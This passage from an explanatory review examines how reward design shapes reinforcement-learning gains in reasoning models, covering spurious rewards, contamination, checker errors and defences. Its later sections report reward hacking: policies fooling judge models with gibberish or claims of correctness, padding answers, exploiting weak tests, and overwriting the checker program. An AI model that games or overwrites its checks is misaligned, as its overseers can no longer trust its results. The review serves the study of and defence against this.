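reward = 1 − |predicted grade − human grade|

If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the verifier earned 0.5.

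Under this rule, a verifier could receive the full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it described a nonexistent error. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier described were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

DeepSeek next trained a proof generator against the verifier. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward if that assessment was accurate. This encouraged it to find and fix mistakes before finishing, and to report any it could not fix.

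As the generator improved, its proofs became harder for the verifier to grade, so DeepSeek retrained the verifier. To label each new proof, DeepSeek ran many assessments of it, then ran more to confirm any reported errors. In the last rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely. DeepSeek now accepted the drawbacks that the R1 paper had cited against learned reward models, including repeated retraining and a more complicated pipeline.

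DeepSeek reports that, with a large amount of computation to write and check its proofs, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a difficult exam for university students. A learned judge can therefore support training on difficult mathematics, at least when its developers start from expert grades, check its criticisms and keep updating it. DeepSeek still used rule-based rewards for ordinary reasoning problems in V3.2, published days later. It added the proof data and the new reward method to an experimental version called V3.2-Speciale.

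## How much of the gain comes from the reward

The models in the replications improved when they were rewarded for correct answers, but that reward may have caused only part of the improvement. Reinforcement learning also adapts a model to the prompt and answer format, and it can strengthen behaviors the model already had.

DeepSeek's early experiments suggested that the gain depends heavily on what the base model learned in pre-training. Its first small models made no meaningful progress on AIME, while Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model that was no larger, improved substantially. These models differed in other ways too, and DeepSeek may not have trained them identically.

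Guo and colleagues give a similar account of R1-Zero. They say that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen so much mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in pre-training that it could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning identified and strengthened the good ones.

A more direct way to measure the reward's contribution is to replace the reward with a bad one while keeping the model and problems the same.

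### Training with wrong and random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps, varying only the rule for giving a rollout 1 or 0. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
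| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

The majority-vote result is the least surprising, since the most common answer is often right. But rewarding answers by coin flip, which carries no information about mathematics, still produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% gave similar gains at different speeds. When the probability was zero, the model didn't change.

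The random reward serves as a control because it carries no information about whether an answer is correct. On this test, the correct-answer reward added only about 8 points more than the random reward did. On AIME 2024, the correct-answer reward added 15.3 points, and the incorrect, random and format rewards each added about 10. On AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended, the correct-answer reward had a clear advantage, and the other three changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

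Shao and colleagues then trained eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with the correct-answer reward. This makes it unlikely that a random or incorrect reward would have produced the results in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where Llama-3.1-8B's average score doubled with a correct-answer reward.

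The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including deliberately bad rewards as controls.

### What the bad rewards strengthened

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that could explain the difference between model families. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run it. For a question about the distance between two points, it wrote a short program and correctly predicted its output, 10.816653826391969. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't.

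Training with the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. With random rewards, the share peaked at 95.6%. If the accuracy of answers with code and of answers without code had each stayed the same, that increase would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59%. So the switch to code could account for roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

The researchers also tested the explanation by making the model use code. When they forced each answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-answer reward still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code isn't the only habit involved. Shao and colleagues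 suggest that less repetition may be another. They also note that many of the incorrect answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have reinforced some largely correct reasoning.

With the correct-answer reward, by contrast, the use of code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The reward still helped when answers with code earned nothing. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning more than when to use Python.

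### Prompts and leaked test questions

Part of the apparent gain may come from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text can raise its accuracy. A post by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

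*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. The template sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores, and much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had reached without the template.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the success of random rewards mainly to contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's pre-training data. To test for this, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

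| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each question. This is hard to explain without memorisation, especially since the effect disappears on newer tests.

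Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with five or ten steps of calculation each. Many answers were long decimals, which the model almost never matched exactly, so the checker gave partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.4 gets a reward of 0.8 and an answer of 9,000 gets about 0.48.

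With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and scored higher than its best of 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversing the reward quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only by helping the model recall memorised answers.

The arithmetic test doesn't fully separate this explanation from Shao and colleagues'. A long calculation can be solved in fewer ways than a competition problem, so the model may have had no better habit for a random reward to strengthen. Both explanations would then predict that random rewards fail on arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for evidence of memorisation, but it assumes part of its conclusion by treating questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

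Contamination matters for the replications because most used Qwen2.5 models and reported scores on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter versions, so the extent of contamination in the 32-billion-parameter model is uncertain. DeepSeek's Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero result on AIME 2025 avoids this problem.

### Why random rewards change the model at all

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when a coin flip decides the reward, a rollout's advantage is zero on average. Increases and decreases in a token's probability should then roughly cancel, but Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping prevents this.

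Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a token that has a probability of 0.85. With ε at 0.2, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, and its lower limit is 0.68. Clipping therefore cancels some decreases but no increases, and the token gradually becomes more likely. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping affects increases and decreases about equally. Random rewards would thus make the model do more of what it already did most often, whether that is writing Python or repeating a memorised answer.

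When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a robust gain, although results varied a lot between runs. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. This calculation is weaker evidence against clipping's importance than it seems, because the unclipped part points in random directions and mostly cancels over time, so a small correction in a constant direction could still matter more.

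Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's strength matters instead. If a model already gets most answers right, a random reward is less likely to reinforce a wrong one. This explains why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, and in a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They argue that contamination therefore can't be the whole explanation, but acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress with random rewards on harder AIME problems. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't consistently help and can make a model worse.

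Researchers have not settled how training on random rewards improves a model. Because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, any lasting gain has to come from something the model could already do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B made large gains within the first 50 steps under nearly every reward tested. Whatever caused those gains seems unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's improvement, because R1-Zero kept improving for thousands of steps. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base with a random reward would test this directly.

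### New ability or greater reliability

Even if the correct-answer reward causes the improvement, it might only make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average scores are:

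| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 16 | 64 | 50 |
| 128 | 96 | 50 |

The trained model's success rate with one attempt, which is what most users care about, is nearly three times the base model's. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can no longer solve one of them.

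*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports this kind of narrowing in real models. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training progressed, and the base models could already generate the solutions that the trained models produced. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so GRPO doesn't seem to be the cause. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model new reasoning patterns.

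Pass@k counts lucky answers, which is a weakness when k is large. Someone guessing AIME answers at random would have a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 63% chance in 1,000. A high score for the base model therefore doesn't prove that it can reason its way to the answer. And if a base model would find a solution only once in a million attempts, training that makes it succeed half the time gives users something they didn't have in practice.

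In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the uncertainty about pre-training by controlling all of it. They trained small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated word problems about subjects such as animals in a zoo. They pre-trained the models on problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used GRPO on problems of different lengths. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which mostly removes lucky guesses.

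On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training worked best on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, and less well on problems that were much easier or much harder.

The pre-training data also mattered. When the researchers put a familiar kind of calculation in a new setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, but worked well at 1%.

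These results suggest that the two sides were studying different problems. Standard mathematics tests resemble much of what models see in pre-training, so reinforcement learning may have little to add at high k. It can add ability on problems just beyond what pre-training covered, by combining skills the model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on problems that get harder in stages. The controlled experiments used tiny models and artificial problems, so it is uncertain how often large models gain ability this way.

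The same idea could explain DeepSeek's early failures. AIME-level problems may have been so hard for its small models that there were almost no correct rollouts to reinforce.

### Comparing a checker with a learned reward

The tests on Llama and OLMo show that the correctness of the reward matters for at least some base models. But a learned reward model that was usually right might have produced much of the same gain as a rule-based reward.

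Short experiments on Qwen2.5-Math are especially poor tests of this, because nearly any reward raises the model's score. In *Stop Summation*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well with a process reward model as with a checker. A random reward might have come fairly close to both, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the two rewards were equally informative. The run with the process reward model later collapsed, which is more informative.

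Other direct comparisons disagree. In *CodeScaler*, a learned reward model did better than test results. In Tulu 3, adding a general preference model to the mathematics checker made the results worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, summarises a comparison by Huang and colleagues between a rule-based checker and a language model fine-tuned to judge answers against a reference. The rule-based checker's mistakes limited how much the policy improved. With the judge, the policy's true accuracy fell after about step 450 while the reward kept rising. The survey also describes an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which a process reward model scored whole answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

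Huang's comparison is the closer match in design, but the judge saw the reference answers, unlike the reward models that DeepSeek mainly objected to. A test of DeepSeek's objection would train the same base model on the same problems in four ways:

1. With a checker.
2. With an outcome reward model that learned from the checker's marks before the run but can't see the reference answers.
3. With the same reward model, retrained regularly on the policy's new answers.
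4. With random rewards, as a control.

The researchers would need to compare the runs after equal numbers of rollouts and after equal GPU time, since the second and third also spend computation on another network. They should use at least one model from outside the Qwen family, repeat each run, and test on problems written after the base model's release. The runs would also have to be long, and at R1-Zero's scale each would cost about $200,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, not counting the reward models, so a smaller policy is more realistic.

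If accuracy peaked and fell with the fixed reward model but kept rising with the checker, that would support DeepSeek's first reason. If retraining the reward model prevented the fall but took much more GPU time to reach the same accuracy, that would support the second. If the fixed reward model did as well as the checker on both measures, DeepSeek could have used either one.

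## Errors in the checkers and reward hacking under rule-based rewards

DeepSeek's first reason for using rule-based rewards holds only if checkers withstand long training better than learned reward models do, which DeepSeek asserted without testing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called rule-based checking resistant to manipulation. Guo and colleagues describe R1's checkers in some detail but give no error rates in their account of the training data.

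Later writers often strengthened the claim. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 2026 survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal says that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking because a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also note that the PRIME paper calls exact matching unhackable. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) write that in mathematics and code "the verifier is exact", although their own experiments are about other tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims only that learned rewards are easier to hack.

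The compiler argument conflates whether the checker applies its rule correctly with whether the rule captures the task. Lean's proof checker is about as reliable as software gets at applying its rules, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, including trivially true statements and others that nobody could prove.

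Ordinary checkers can fail in more places. The reference answer may be wrong, the code that extracts and compares answers may miss a match, the tests may be incomplete, or the setup may let the policy change the checker.

### Right answers that checkers reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured how often mathematics checkers are wrong. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, including DeepScaleR's and Open-Reasoner-Zero's, and had several models answer them. GPT-4o judged each response against the reference answer, and on a sample of 200 its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers then ran three popular open-source checkers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1.

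When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and as few as 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the newer and harder sets. Typically, a checker would fail to match 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

These tests were fairly easy because most of the questions had been chosen for having answers that a rule could check. Gupta and Joshi report that in a later version of the study, rules accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions. They also describe an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four common checker configurations accepted from 54% to 95% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. A paper that names its checker but not the settings therefore leaves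 out much of what determines the error rate.

Rule-based checkers reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve. Hugging Face's Math-Verify accepted about 92% of correct answers from the two R1-distilled models, a lower share than for the weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that some difficult questions, which only strong models can solve, have answers that the rules grade incorrectly. A model that improves during training would solve more of these questions. Whole-number answers, like those DAPO used, avoid most of these errors.

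If the reference answer is in an unusual form, the checker may reject every correct rollout for that question, in which case the group gives GRPO no training signal. This seems to be common. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors within groups of eight rollouts, where 1 means they always fail together, although shared difficulty may explain part of that. If the checker rejects only some of the correct rollouts, training pushes the policy towards the accepted way of writing the answer. In one controlled experiment, the checker rejected English responses and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

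Huang and colleagues measured how much checker errors hurt training by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. With Math-Verify alone as the checker, the model averaged 55.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. The average rose to 58.3% when a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecked each answer that Math-Verify rejected. Part of this difference arose because a rule-based checker also graded the benchmarks. When GPT-4o graded them instead, the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0.

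Another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Fixing such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8% to 54.5%. A difference of a few points matters when comparing benchmark results, but the false negatives did not stop the model from learning in either case.

### Language models that compare answers with a reference

A language model used as a judge can recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours. Guo and colleagues considered such a judge robust against reward hacking as long as it has a reference answer. Experiments by Huang's group suggest that some of these judges are robust but others are highly vulnerable.

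In this setup, a rule checks each answer first, and a language model then checks only the answers the rule rejected. The model can therefore overturn a rejection but not an acceptance. This recovers correct answers that the rule wrongly rejected, but any wrong answer the model accepts is a new false positive.

The small reasoning model behind the 58.3% had not been specially trained to check answers. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it for checking, and it improved on their static test of answers the rule had rejected. It found 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But when the fine-tuned model was used as the judge in training, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to get credit by writing a single punctuation mark or a long stretch of gibberish.

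They then tested a range of judges on wrong answers built from 13 such patterns, using about 471 problems. The table shows how often two of the patterns worked.

| Judge | Writes reasoning first? | Meaningless symbols accepted (%) | Claims to be correct accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | 44.4 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 22.7 | 42.9 |
| Huang's fine-tuned 1.5B model | Yes | 29.5 | 27.6 |
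| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 5.9 | 28.5 |
| xVerify, 3B | No | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The judges that wrote out their reasoning were generally easier to fool. This is compatible with Kimi k1.5's finding that reasoning before the judgement made the verifier far more accurate, because the Kimi team's spot checks measured accuracy, not resistance to deliberately misleading answers. Reasoning may help a judge make difficult comparisons and also create more opportunities for a misleading answer to influence its judgement.

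Huang's group tested only judges with 7 billion parameters or fewer, but larger judges can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi report a study that tried meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases on larger judges. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted them 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. In a training run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up containing only the same two-word opening.

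Even with a reference answer, a judge model can be wrong about whether a response contains it. DeepSeek documented using such a judge to select fine-tuning examples, which tested it less severely than reinforcement learning would have, because no policy was being trained to maximize its scores.

One direct comparison on MATH-500, also from Gupta and Joshi, shows the trade-off:

| Checker | Right answers rejected (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
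|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.4 | 0 |
| Language model | 16.2 | 33.6 |

### How a wrong verdict changes the update

Return to the group of eight rollouts in which two are right and every rollout has the correct format. If the checker makes mistakes, GRPO computes the advantages from whatever it accepted:

| Checker's mistakes | Accepted right answer | Rejected right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Rejected wrong answer |
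|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | – | – | −0.58 |
| Rejects one right answer | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.29 | – | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Makes both mistakes | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the last row, the update reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as a right one and penalises a right answer as though it were wrong. Right answers still have a higher mean advantage, at +0.58 compared with −0.19 for wrong answers. The checker's two mistakes reduce the gap between these means by two-thirds, from 2.31 with a perfect checker to 0.77.

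A theory by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, generalises this calculation to errors that strike at random. It uses one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Here the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers rejected. The example has rates of 1/6 and 1/2, so J is 1/3, which is the fraction of the signal that was left. The theory predicts that:

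- if J is above zero, the policy learns in the right direction but more slowly;
- if J is zero, it learns nothing, because right and wrong answers get the same average reward;
- if J is below zero, wrong answers earn more and training makes the policy worse.

On the MATH-500 figures above, the rule has a J of about 0.90 and the language model has a J of about 0.50, so both are usable by this measure.

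Experiments with artificial errors mostly agree. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when just 30% were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

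Random checker errors can lower a model's final performance as well as slow its training, because a weaker reward signal can't move the policy as far against a KL penalty. In runs with such a penalty and a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs also left out clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

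Researchers disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, false positives did more damage at the same J. At a J of 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study on GSM8K that found false negatives more damaging. When errors are random, which type is worse may depend on the task, since a false negative does the most damage where right answers are scarce.

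### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Checkers usually fail on particular formats, inputs or phrases, which a policy can learn to produce. Random errors are rarer and fairly harmless, because if the checker accepts a wrong answer by chance, the policy gains no advantage by writing a similar one next time.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of checker errors by building flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a particular opening triggered the flaw, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it at the start of training.

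As with the rubric judges, an error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand barely changes J, but if those responses reliably earn full reward, training can make them typical.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes the policy worse. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Let p be the share of all responses that the checker accepts, and q the share of those that are hacks. The share of all responses that are both accepted and right is then p(1 − q). An invented run shows how the reward can mislead:

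| Point in training | Accepted, p (%) | Hacks among accepted, q (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 10 | 36 |
| Middle | 70 | 30 | 49 |
| Late | 95 | 60 | 38 |

The reward rises throughout. Up to the middle of the run, the policy is also getting better, even though hacks are becoming more common. After that it gets worse. The turning point comes when:

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

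The left side is how much the policy loses because a larger share of accepted responses are hacks, and the right side is how much it gains because more responses pass.

q grows for two reasons. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so they tend to reinforce themselves once they are common. Learning from right answers also promotes hacks if the changes that separate right answers from rejected ones favour hacks even more than right answers. Learning to write programs that look complete might be an example, if satisfying the tests is easier than solving the problem. In other cases, learning from right answers can suppress hacks.

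Moya and colleagues tested reward hacking on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were right.

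Both the flaw and the model's habit of exploiting it were planted in the experiment, so it shows how bad the outcome can be, not how likely it is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a milder account, in which training raises the total probability of accepted responses without changing the mix of right and wrong ones among them. That account clearly doesn't fit the digit experiment, where hacks went from about half of the accepted answers to nearly all. The paper's practical advice still fits both results. It recommends checking whether accepted wrong answers are ones the model already produces across many prompts, because training reinforces a trick on every prompt where it works.

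Moya's group also prove that nobody can find these errors from the training record alone. The checker can give the same rewards whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong, so the policy makes the same updates and the logs look the same. More logging therefore doesn't help, and somebody has to check some accepted answers by other means.

### Reward hacking against fixed programs

Several studies have found policies exploiting checkers that contain no neural network. Helff and colleagues (April 2026) used inductive reasoning tasks, in which a model sees labelled examples and must infer the general rule behind them. If 4, 10 and 16 are labelled "yes" and 3 and 7 are labelled "no", a good answer might be "even numbers". The checker tested only whether the response labelled each example correctly, so a response that listed "yes" for 4, 10 and 16 and "no" for 3 and 7 would also pass.

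According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained with verifiable rewards used this kind of listing on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run, the reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. This happened even though the checker applied its rule correctly to every response. R1-Zero's logic data also contained puzzles with automatic checks, but DeepSeek describes their answers as options or numbers, which gives a model less opportunity to use this shortcut.

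Arunkumar and colleagues set up a case where they could compute the true score exactly. Their policy had to explain why a security program allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out every minimal set of features that settles each decision. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different rewards:

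| Reward | Reward at the end | True score (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Naming more features never lowers the second reward, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it named eight features when three were enough. The policy scored very well on this reward even as its explanations got worse.

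The last row is the closest to R1-Zero's accuracy reward, because it checks only the final decision. The model didn't hack this reward. It already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps its rollouts all received the same reward and it learned nothing. A reward for final answers can't improve the reasoning behind answers that are already correct.

A policy has more to exploit in programming tasks because tests cover only some inputs. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey used an automated attacker on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The study didn't train a policy, so it measures the opportunity to exploit the tests, not whether a model would learn to do so.

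Policies don't always learn to exploit errors in the checker. When researchers trained a policy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems with incomplete tests, the gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the reward for wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. The wrong programs probably passed for many unrelated reasons, leaving no single trick for the policy to learn.

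The danger is greater when a model can alter the tests. Khalifa and colleagues built a version of the Countdown game in which the model writes code and can overwrite the program that checks that code. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. They also fine-tuned six models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those solutions overwrote the checker. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began doing the same within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts.

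Distillation can pass reward hacks on to later models. A developer who selects fine-tuning examples with a flawed checker will keep the hacked solutions that passed it, so the next model starts training already able to use the same hacks.

The effects may also spread beyond the tasks with the flawed checker. *Wrong the Same Way* cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking in production training generalised into broader misalignment, or unwanted behaviour outside the hacked tasks. If that holds for other models, an exploited coding test could affect a model's behaviour on other tasks as well as its coding accuracy.

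### Defences

The obvious defence against reward hacking in code is better tests, and these have to be thorough even when they are hidden from the policy. DeepSeek kept its tests hidden, but the reward still depended on which programs passed. Over enough rollouts, a policy trained on that signal can find a gap in the tests.

Moya and colleagues tested the audits in the last row of this table. Gupta and Joshi report the other results.

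| Defence | Measured effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks the rule's rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points more accuracy, for 6% more time per step | Nobody reported the small model's own false positives |
| Repairing the 18 weakest MBPP test suites | About half of the credit for wrong programs removed | Suites that nobody audited |
| A stricter check for the logic task | Gap between reward and true score close to zero | Only this shortcut |
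| Hardening the graders of tool-using agents | Exploits down from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases | Tested in evaluation, not training |
| Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits | Average false positives in training down from 655 to 42 | Newly found exploits still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% of answers right, compared with 2.2% without audits | One small artificial task |

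Simply penalising the hacks found in an audit could also lower the probability of right answers that resemble them. To avoid this, Moya's group compute the change that would make the audited hacks less likely, then remove the part that would affect how many answers the checker accepts overall, so the probability the hacks lose goes to right answers. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, only slightly more than auditing a quarter of them. The method requires a reliable way to identify which accepted answers are wrong, and on difficult problems that may mean paying experts.

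Using a perfect checker only occasionally has limited benefit. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a trusted checker every tenth step allowed a run that otherwise stalled to improve slowly. Preventing a collapse required a trusted checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Arunkumar's group tried to catch the problem before training. They wrote sample explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The checker that tested whether the features were enough preferred the worse one 21% of the time. The group predicted what kind of failure each reward would cause from these counts, a short trial run, and whether the checker tended to score too high or too low. The size of the damage did not replicate across their setups.

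For instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", some developers supplement the rule with a preference model or a language-model judge, so that a response has to be useful as well as compliant. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this requires keeping another model in memory and running it during training. DeepSeek had chosen rule-based rewards partly to avoid this overhead.

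The evidence for all these defences is thin. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models.

### Whether rules removed the problem

DeepSeek's premise holds up well for mathematics with short answers, where a rule-based reward was safer than a fine-tuned judge. In the training runs by Huang and colleagues, the rule's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's ratings, while the judge's reward diverged from them. Nearly all of the rule's errors were rejections of correct answers, which slow learning and can lower the final score but don't reward nonsense. These runs were far shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, so a rare false positive could still have emerged later.

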